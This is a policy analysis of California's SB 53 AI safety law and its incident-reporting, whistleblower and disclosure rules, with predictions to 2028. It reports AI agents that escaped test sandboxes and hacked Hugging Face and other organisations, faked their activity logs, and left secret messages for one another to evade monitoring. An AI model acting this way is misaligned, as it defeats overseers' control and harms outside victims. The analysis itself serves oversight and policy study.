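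Researchers should also score the documents without knowing which version is newer, and give credit for specific facts, such as hours of testing or the score that would trigger a safeguard. Otherwise Meta's 57 new commitments would count as a large improvement even if they were all boilerplate. Because the rules cover only a handful of developers, one company's rewrite could still change the result, so the study would need several years of frameworks and model reports to be convincing.

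## Are AI developers reporting serious incidents to the authorities?

Anyone can check whether a developer has published a safety framework or a model report, but incident reporting is harder to check because only the developer may know that an incident happened. The developer must notice the event, decide that it meets the legal definition of a critical safety incident, and report it confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services. If it fails at any of these steps, the office receives no report, just as it would if no incident had occurred.

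The number of reports is a poor guide to the number of incidents. Suppose a developer's models get round its controls 100 times in a year, and the company notices 60 of these and reports three. The next year it installs better monitoring and notices 90 out of 100, but its lawyers read the definition of a reportable incident more narrowly and it reports one. Reports to the state would fall by two-thirds, although the models got round the controls just as often.

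SB 53 had more potential to change how developers report incidents than whether they publish safety frameworks, which most large developers already did. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, looked for frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found none. OpenAI told the institute that it had plans for responding to safety incidents, but it discussed containing a problem, not when to tell a government. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had agreed to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities with one another, but it was unclear how they used the agreement.

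### Which incidents the law covers

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) require harm that has already happened.

| Event | Harm required before the developer must report |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm, most naturally read as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
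| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to elicit it |

A fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion threshold. Arnold and Llerena (2026) say in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York and Illinois use the same definition. They object that a government would learn little new from a law limited to massive harm. An accident that killed 51 people would be in the news long before the 15-day deadline.

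The deception clause is the only one that can give an early warning, but it is hard to apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a test in which a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from a closed-off system and get a message out. The model did, then also built a route to the wider internet, which the researcher had not asked for. It is debatable whether that extra step fell outside the test, and unclear whether a model deceives anyone by doing more than it was told. A developer has to answer such questions before it knows whether it must report, and often before it has finished investigating.

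### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a closed environment, with some of their usual safety filters switched off. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the environment. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, apparently to find the test answers.

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to July 11 to 13. Hugging Face detected and stopped it without OpenAI's help, and announced the breach on July 16. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but KQED's account of the statement includes no date or agency names.

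If the intrusion was a critical safety incident and OpenAI discovered it on July 20, the company had to report it by August 4. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later said that SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

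Nobody was physically hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception clause could have applied. Arnold and Llerena analysed the case in July and doubted that it met every part of the clause, partly because the public didn't yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an outside investigation. According to Mission Local, it found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks much more like deceiving a developer to get round its monitoring. Snow had testified before the report came out.

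Sources also disagree about whether the law's exemption for tests covers the incident. The statute excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking, so Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably falls outside the exemption. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better, and KQED's would let developers avoid reporting almost anything a model did during a test.

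The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena point out that a hack with limited damage falls far short of mass injury. But the statute's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both without being instructed to. OpenAI may therefore have had a duty to report once it knew about the faked logs, but the word "materially" also permits the state's view.

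A report to California might have added little to OpenAI's public statement, which already contained more than SB 53 requires. The law asks only for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Under the European Code of Practice, a company must also describe the chain of events, the root cause and its corrective actions. It must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

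The 15-day reporting period starts on the date of discovery, which is less certain than it appears. METR and Redwood agreed to examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated or fixed the problem. Encode's Nathan Calvin told Mission Local that what the company knew and when was still an open question.

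### Other break-ins

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The tests dated back to April, so the public learned of the earliest ones at least three months later. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover these incidents either. If the models attacked real systems because of a setup mistake, the case for reporting is weaker than it was for OpenAI, since a model that follows a badly designed test hasn't necessarily deceived its developer. Incident reports are confidential, so the public can't check whether Anthropic told the Office of Emergency Services anyway.

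In another case, AI agents hijacked a German website in May. The public didn't learn of OpenAI's link to the hijacking until Reuters reported it in September. Mission Local lists this among the incidents that SB 53 didn't cover. The state law also didn't require OpenAI to tell the website's owner.

The law would probably apply in the same way if a model got into a government health-insurance portal and read people's medical records. A loss of privacy is not a bodily injury, so the developer would have to report the incident only if the deception clause applied. California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but that duty falls on the organisation that lost the data, which might not know that an AI model was responsible.

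Reported incidents may be a small share of the total. On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, which he called "only one of 80 known incidents" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He also said OpenAI had failed to provide detailed information on dozens of others (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had worked constructively with Bonta's office.

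The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the incidents were, since some may have been as minor as a model visiting a website it was supposed to avoid. But the lawsuit shows that California relied little on its new reporting law. According to CBS News and Lecher, the suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general ban on unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. Other states also used their ordinary powers. By early August, 15 attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records of the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).

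Changing the law now has wide support. In August, OpenAI itself called for California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). On September 18, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend a wider definition of reportable incidents, covering "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The recommendations were due on November 16.

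California can't easily make this change without new legislation. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but not its definition of "critical safety incident". New York's regulator will have more freedom because it can add reporting duties by rule.

### What only the state can see

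Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries cover the kind of model involved in the Hugging Face intrusion, which was more capable than anything its developer had released. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the confidential portal through which developers file both the summaries and incident reports. Both are exempt from public-records requests, with no time limit.

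The office may pass an incident report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or another state agency, but SB 53 doesn't give it the same permission for the summaries. It must restrict those to staff who specifically need to see them, so the public can't tell whether each company has filed. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

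California's legislators justified the secrecy by arguing that publication could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. A report might, for example, describe a weakness that the company hasn't fixed yet. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* adds that details of internal use could reveal a company's research plans to competitors, or help attackers and misbehaving models evade its safeguards. Disclosing that a company has moved a large share of its computing power to internal research might also push rivals to make the same move. And a company may write more frankly if it doesn't expect its report to be published.

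Secrecy also has drawbacks. Arnold and Llerena argue that information is of little use to a state agency with limited authority, especially when the federal government is better placed to deal with a threat to national security. They also found that outside experts, including employees of rival developers, were invaluable in understanding the Hugging Face intrusion once the facts were public. Those experts could not have helped if the facts had only been reported confidentially.

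Developers could publish some of this information safely. A company could disclose how long its models usually work without human direction, or what share of the changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, while sending the details of its monitoring only to regulators. The argument for secrecy is strongest before a company fixes a weakness, so delaying publication would often be enough. The state could also publish the date of each company's filing without revealing its contents.

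The office's anonymised yearly report on incidents, which starts in January 2027, doesn't have to cover the internal-use summaries. Anonymity will be difficult because there are so few large developers. A single sentence about agents that attacked another company might identify the developer, and if officials remove such details, the report may contain little information. A report of zero incidents could mean that nothing serious happened, that serious events fell outside the definition, or that a company broke the law by not reporting an incident.

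### Who would discover an unreported incident?

The known cases came to light in different ways. Hugging Face noticed a break-in, and journalists connected OpenAI to the German website. METR and Redwood could investigate only because OpenAI let them. Members of the public can report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but the office doesn't have to review these reports.

An incident with no outside victim would be much harder for the state to discover. Suppose a model tampers with the software that monitors it and an engineer finds the altered records a week later. No customer or other company would notice. The deception clause covers this kind of event, but if the company didn't report it, the state would depend on an employee to reveal it.

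SB 53 gives employees on safety teams some useful protection. Developers must tell them about their rights, and they can use an existing state whistleblower hotline. If a company retaliates, a court can order it to stop before the case is decided, and the order stays in force during an appeal. When deciding whether to issue the order, the court must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other employees from speaking up. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

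The main weakness of the whistleblower protections is that they cover too few people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), an article for the San Francisco Public Press, criticises late amendments that limited the protections to people in critical safety roles. They exclude thousands of other employees, as well as freelancers, temporary staff, outside partners and board members. The engineer who finds the altered records may maintain servers and have no responsibility for safety.

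Winshell's title is overstated, however, because SB 53 specifically preserves other employees' right to report violations of the act under California's general whistleblower law. Safety staff can also report a violation that hasn't injured anyone, or a specific and substantial danger before it causes harm.

The narrow definition of an incident also weakens protection for whistleblowers. If an event doesn't count as a critical safety incident, the company breaks no reporting rule by hiding it. To be protected, a safety employee who reveals it must show reasonable cause to believe that it points to a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or to some other breach of the act, such as a failure to follow the company's framework. An engineer who relies on general whistleblower law needs a violation of some kind. After a case like Hugging Face, where lawyers disagree about whether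 there was a duty to report, an employee who spoke up would be taking a considerable risk. A wider definition would strengthen the whistleblower protections without any change to their wording.

The Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports, is also missing from SB 53's list of recipients for protected whistleblower disclosures. An employee who tells the office about an incident the developer failed to report may have to rely on general whistleblower law for protection. Legislators could fix this by adding the office to the list.

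It is too early to judge how well SB 53's whistleblower protections work. Employee reports are exempt from public-records requests, so the lack of a publicly known case would prove little. The Attorney General must publish anonymised information about these reports each year, starting in January 2027.

### What other industries do to get more reports

In most dangerous industries, governments collect reports from many more people. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) looks for design choices that might suit AI by comparing incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

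Their best example of high reporting is collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. One study they cite estimated that 91 percent of these collisions reached the databases of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Employees of the FAA's air traffic organisation supplied 7 percent of all reports and added information to another 7 percent that others had also filed. If nobody else would have filed the first 7 percent, coverage without these employees would have been about 85 percent (91 × 0.93).

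That is a modest gain from one extra source, and the study didn't test what would have happened without it. Bird strikes are also unusually easy to report. They often leave visible damage, several people may know about them, and nobody is likely to lose a job over one. An AI developer has more reason to stay silent about an incident and often controls all the evidence, so extra sources may matter more in AI.

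The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians. Research on an emergency room found that staff identified most new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers identified others. The AI equivalent of the FAA's programmes would be separate channels for engineers, outside evaluators, cloud providers and companies whose systems a model has attacked. California has one portal for both developers and the public.

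Wei and Heim also distinguish between systems meant to help an industry learn from mistakes and those meant to hold companies responsible. Few systems do both well, because people are less willing to describe their mistakes to an authority that might fine them. Some industries therefore use one channel to collect reports for learning and another to investigate violations.

Under SB 53, a large developer that reports an incident may give the state evidence that it broke its own safety framework, which carries a fine of up to $1 million. Failing to report carries the same maximum, but the state is much less likely to find out about an incident inside the company if the developer doesn't report it. If a developer thinks that reporting has a 40 percent chance of leading to the full fine, and not reporting only a 5 percent chance, its expected fine is $400,000 for reporting and $50,000 for not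 reporting. Raising the maximum for both violations to $10 million would multiply both figures by ten, so not reporting would still be cheaper.

The state could reverse this by fining companies less for framework violations that they report promptly, or much more for incidents that they conceal. It could also collect reports of less serious incidents in a separate system that the Attorney General cannot use to seek fines. For the same reason, Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some of their reports. This would make it harder to punish a particular company, so it suits near misses better than incidents that have already hurt someone.

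## Would compulsory AI safety reporting have the effects seen in other industries?

Frontier AI shares some features with industries where disclosure laws worked well, and others with industries where they had little effect. Its few, well-known companies are easy to watch, but a claim about what a model can do is much harder to check than a count of injured miners.

### How frontier AI differs from the industries studied

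SB 53's main duties fall on perhaps half a dozen companies, whereas the sustainability mandates covered thousands. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, counts three clear leaders in the United States (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) and lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft among the other American developers of frontier models. With so few companies, outsiders notice a missing report within days. They can also spot an unusual one easily, as they could when Facebook reported 886 complaints, a figure that stood out beside YouTube's and Twitter's totals. The small number of companies should therefore increase the law's effect on whether they publish. It does less to improve the reports' content, because the companies can read one another's frameworks and settle on the same cautious phrases.

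Earlier voluntary reporting should make the measured effect of a law smaller. In Europe, the companies that had reported little before the directive responded most, and few large AI developers fit that description. But comparing reporting before and after a law can understate its effect if some developers would otherwise have stopped reporting. Suppose five of six developers publish a framework before a law and all six do afterwards, a rise of 17 percentage points. If, without the law, competition would have led two of the five to stop and the sixth would never have started, only three would now be publishing, so the law's true effect is 50 points.

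Safety is also harder to measure at an AI developer than at a mine. There is no agreed unit for the chance that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, and a test score depends partly on how hard the tester tried to draw out the ability. Koonin (2026) argues in *Regulating AI Development* that structural features of frontier development weaken traditional regulatory approaches. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) contrasts SB 53 with nuclear regulation, which relies on inspections, verification and continuing monitoring as well as reports. Because safety is hard to measure, compulsory reporting should have a smaller effect on both the content and accuracy of AI developers' reports. One exception is hours of outside testing, if a developer chooses to promise them, because they are as easy to count as injuries.

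AI safety reports have better-informed readers than most sustainability reports. Rival developers, academics, evaluation groups such as METR and watchdogs such as the Midas Project study them closely, and large customers may increasingly do so too. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* that businesses now provide most of OpenAI's revenue, compared with 30 percent in earlier periods. In *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advises such customers to review their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting obligations. Expert readers notice omissions, so mandatory reporting should affect the content of AI safety reports more than it affected that of sustainability reports. Customers will probably have less effect on developers' conduct, since catastrophic risk falls mostly on other people.

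Public AI safety reports will probably contain less than reports required by a similar law in another industry, because publishing test details that could help attackers or competitors harms an AI developer more than publishing an injury count harms a mine. Sending the details only to a regulator avoids much of this harm, but it also keeps them from expert readers.

The technology also changes faster than the reports. METR concluded in November that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving at about twice the previous rate, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). At that rate, a framework reviewed every year becomes as outdated between reviews as one reviewed every two years did before. Frequent releases bring frequent model reports, which makes comparison easier. But a developer that expects its tests to be obsolete in six months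 has a legitimate reason to describe them vaguely in its framework, and a developer that wants to disclose less can give the same reason. Rapid change should therefore reduce the effect of compulsory reporting on what the reports contain.

The last difference is the regulator's capacity. California has nobody whose job is to compare frameworks with model reports, which should make the law's effect smaller, especially on accuracy. The state could fix this more easily than the Food and Drug Administration could, because it would have to read a few frameworks and probably a few dozen model reports a year, rather than thousands of clinical trials. But it would need qualified staff, whom the developers also want to hire. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on carrying out SB 53, lists one contributor who is now at California's Office of Emergency Services, one now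 at Anthropic and one now at OpenAI. New York's new office and the European Commission's AI Office may have more capacity, and so more effect.

### Who controls the AI developers?

All five of the best-known American developers have concentrated control, but it takes unusual forms. In early December 2026 the position was:

| Developer | Who has control | Shares publicly traded? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director | No |
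| Anthropic | A trust elects four of seven directors; the co-founders hold 50.1% of general votes | Yes, since November 19, 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Parent company Alphabet, in which founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half the votes | Yes, through Alphabet |
| Meta | Founder Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with ten votes each | Yes |
| xAI | Parent company SpaceX, under Elon Musk | Yes, through SpaceX |

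OpenAI's *Our structure* states that the foundation can appoint all the directors of the business. The foundation held only about 26 percent of the business when the company adopted this structure in October 2025, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*. Microsoft held slightly more, at 27 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. Later funding rounds may have changed both figures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is one of the foundation's eight board members, so he has a say in choosing the directors who supervise him.

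Anthropic's seven co-founders own an entity called Founder LLC, which holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Ordinary shareholders split the other 49.9 percent. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. All seven founders, together with a majority of the voting shareholders, can dissolve it. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally to neutralise the trust in a dispute over, for example, whether to hold a model back for more tests.

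Research on family firms fits Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX best, but only loosely, because the Italian studies grouped founders with heirs and mostly covered much smaller companies. The studies do suggest that a controlling owner can tolerate a lot of outside criticism, as Meta's has. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, Meta agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who tried to raise such issues at annual meetings. A $1 million fine is unlikely to deter a company that held out against a liability of that size.

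Chinese research found that companies whose owners' share of the votes exceeded their financial stake improved their investment decisions more under the reporting rule. At first sight, OpenAI and Anthropic closely fit this description. The OpenAI Foundation held about a quarter of OpenAI's shares but chose all the directors. Anthropic's co-founders have 50.1 percent of the general votes, but their holdings, at roughly $20 billion each in a company worth about $1 trillion, total around 14 percent.

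But the danger in China was that a family would move money from the listed company into its other businesses. Anthropic's trustees have no shares and no other business to enrich. Its investors instead face the risk that the company will give up profit for its mission, as Anthropic warns in its prospectus. The Chinese result is therefore weak evidence about companies under a trust or a nonprofit.

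State ownership is a slightly better comparison for the OpenAI Foundation, because both owners have a declared public purpose. In China, state companies sometimes concentrated on subjects that politicians favoured. A foundation that wants to show how much good its company does might encourage longer reports on cures for disease than on dangerous test results, though nobody has tested this.

The earlier model of disclosure shows what might happen if a company's controller really does put its mission ahead of money. Publishing cost 20 points in that model, and the expected penalty for silence was 5. Let k be the weight that the controller gives to money, including both the commercial cost of publishing (c) and the penalty (p). Companies then stay silent if they score below:

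T = 2k(c − p)

Ordinary shareholders give money full weight (k = 1), so the penalty lowers the cut-off from 40 to 30. Trustees who give money a quarter of that weight (k = 0.25) have a cut-off of 2 × 0.25 × 20 = 10 without the penalty and 2 × 0.25 × 15 = 7.5 with it. Their company would publish almost everything even without the penalty, so adding it would have little effect. Control by such trustees could make a developer more open while reducing the law's effect.

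Real trustees may not behave like this. Anthropic had the highest-scoring safety framework before SB 53 took effect, but it scored only 34 percent, so the trust had not produced close to full disclosure.

### Would a stock market listing add pressure?

OpenAI is the only one of the five without publicly traded shares, but that may soon change. In June, it announced a confidential filing for a listing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Altman said in September that the company had delayed its plans, but Ryan describes it as preparing to list in 2027.

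Evidence from American mining suggests that investors could supply some of the pressure that SB 53's small fine lacks. Mining companies' share prices fell by an average of 0.7 percent when they announced an imminent-danger order. For a company worth $1 trillion, the same fall would be $7 billion, or 7,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation. Anthropic's employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its equity, according to NPR, so a 0.7 percent fall would cost them about $1.6 billion in total. That gives them a reason to prevent a dangerous incident, but also a reason to keep quiet about one.

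Investors can also sue listed companies over misleading statements, and in 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission began to require these companies to announce a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Under that rule, Anthropic might have to announce the theft of its model weights even if nobody were hurt, which SB 53 doesn't require.

In securities law, though, "material" means important to a reasonable investor, not dangerous to the public. A worrying result on a biological weapons test might have no effect on a company's earnings. The mining law avoided this problem by listing the violations that companies must report. American securities law has no such list for AI safety, and companies can use general language to meet their general duty to describe risks. For example, Anthropic warned investors that there "can be no assurance" that its safeguards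 will prove adequate, which any company could say about its own safeguards.

Investors in Alphabet and SpaceX may react even less strongly to an AI safety problem, because AI is only one part of each company's much larger business.

Shareholders may also oppose what safety campaigners want. If a company makes a safety decision that is bad for profits, "the stock price will react", Tallarita told NPR. Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley's law school pointed out that Anthropic felt it was ahead of its competitors when it held back its Mythos model for months. A stock market listing may therefore make a developer more careful about what it reports but less willing to delay a profitable model.

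### Arguments for and against disclosure laws

The main defence of SB 53 is that it will help legislators write better laws later. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of academics wrote at Governor Newsom's request, first outlined the approach that Singer and colleagues call "trust but verify". Developers design their own safeguards but must disclose the evidence, and public bodies get the means to check it. Singer and colleagues present this as a way out of a dilemma, since legislators may lock in bad rules if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* similarly argues for building an evidence base without stalling a valuable technology.

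Companies largely choose which evidence to produce, because they decide what to test and how to summarise the results. California also concluded that the Hugging Face intrusion, probably the most instructive incident of 2026, didn't have to be reported at all. A legislature that relied only on SB 53 filings might have learned less about it than newspaper readers did. Singer and colleagues accept much of this objection and call the law a "critical first step". Their case depends on California also taking the further steps they recommend, which are to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

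Stanford Law School's gap analysis rates SB 53 against ten principles on a four-level scale and finds partial alignment with three, vague alignment with five and no alignment with two. It argues that catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated capabilities, verified compliance and institutions to verify it, and that SB 53 secures only statements of intent.

Some of these ratings have little to do with catastrophic risk. One of the two zeros is for data stewardship, which includes intellectual property rights. A stronger reply is that SB 53 requires developers to comply with what they publish, so a statement of intent is more like a contract than a press release. That reply is convincing only where the promises are specific, and many of them aren't. The analysis also acknowledges that California had already rejected a stricter bill, SB 1047, which included mandatory audits and a power to stop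 some releases. The realistic alternative to SB 53 may have been no law.

Shen and colleagues question transparency rules on different grounds. Besides the enforcement gap, they describe a "specification gap" between a law's purpose and the facts it makes companies disclose. For example, a California law requires developers to state whether their training data includes personal information. That statement doesn't tell people whether their own medical records are included, which they could learn only through some form of access to the data. The third gap is an "impact gap", which occurs when companies disclose what the law requires but neither their practices nor public understanding changes. Shen and colleagues cite the legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who argue that most people neither understand compulsory disclosures nor find them useful.

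That last point is weaker for frontier AI, where a few dozen expert readers matter more than the general public. The fall in mining injuries also shows that a disclosure law can change conduct, and Shen and colleagues want transparency to be better designed, not reduced. The specification gap they describe is the more serious problem for SB 53. The law aims to reduce catastrophic risk, but a developer can satisfy part of it with a summary too short for anyone to judge the risk.

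Support for these laws extends beyond people who favour heavy regulation. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can keep up. But legislators can still provide for standards without writing detailed rules into a statute. ARI proposes letting federal agencies set standards, drawing on the industry's best practices, and hold companies to them. An agency can usually revise a standard faster than a legislature can amend a law.

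Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that the debate focuses too much on developers, that managing risk in the industries that use AI is just as important, and that developers can't do it alone. This is right about many everyday risks. A hospital, for example, can decide how its doctors use a model. But only the developer can report what an unreleased model is doing on the developer's own computers.

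The cost argument is mostly about having several laws at once. In a debate reported by Keith, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, warned that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most and might drive some services out of a state. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, calls a patchwork of rules costly and self-defeating, and wants a single federal law that overrides the states.

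These objections are stronger against AI regulation in general than against the frontier laws. The three state laws share most of their text, and their demanding duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A developer that hired 20 full-time compliance staff at $500,000 each would spend $10 million a year, which is 2 percent of revenue at the threshold and 0.05 percent for a company with $20 billion. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* also describes disclosure as a lighter burden than technical mandates or approval before release.

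Changing their conduct would cost developers more than the paperwork would. The safer mines lost productivity worth about 0.9 percent of revenue, and the same share for a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would be $180 million a year. Whether that is too much depends on how much risk the changes remove.

### Four predictions

These predictions run to the end of 2028 and assume that Congress doesn't override the state laws. As Tam notes, none of the federal proposals has become law. The percentages are judgements, not the output of a statistical model.

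There is about a 95 percent chance that large developers will publish a model report at release for at least nine in ten of their new frontier models. There are few such companies, a missing report is easy to spot, and most of the companies published reports before the law required them to. The exceptions will probably involve disputes over whether an update counts as a "substantially modified" model.

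Developers' frameworks will cover more of the subjects on the statutory lists, but there is about a 65 percent chance that their promises will be no more specific on average than they were in 2025. The European directive often increased the amount of information reported without clearly improving its quality, and SB 53 adds legal risk to every precise promise. Model reports have a better chance of improving, because business customers and expert readers want the results. The first Illinois audits could change this forecast because auditors need something to check, although a developer that chooses its own auditor may prefer to make few promises that can be checked.

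**Accuracy.** California's law alone will probably make little difference to whether reports are true (about 70 percent confidence). Reports in Gujarat became much more accurate when someone other than the audited company chose the auditors and checked their work, and no AI law yet requires both. Illinois's audits should help, but they have only about a 10 percent chance of matching Gujarat's 80 percent fall in false readings.

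Incident reports are likely to be the weakest part, even where the duty to report is wider than California's. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI told the European AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion but did not report the RubyGems incident of May 2026, and it hasn't said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal. There is about an 85 percent chance that journalists, victims or employees will reveal at least one other serious incident that a developer had not reported to any of the state authorities.

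**Conduct.** There is about a 60 percent chance that the laws will lead at least one large developer to run a test, add a safeguard or delay a release. The chance of an average improvement as large as the 13 percent fall in mining injuries is perhaps 10 percent. The mining law publicised federal inspectors' findings, while SB 53 gives readers a company's own account, which most of them can do little with. If conduct does improve, the biggest changes will probably come at developers with the least thorough safety practices, as they did among European companies. This is the least certain of the four predictions, because developers rarely explain why they add a test and have even less reason to explain why they drop one.
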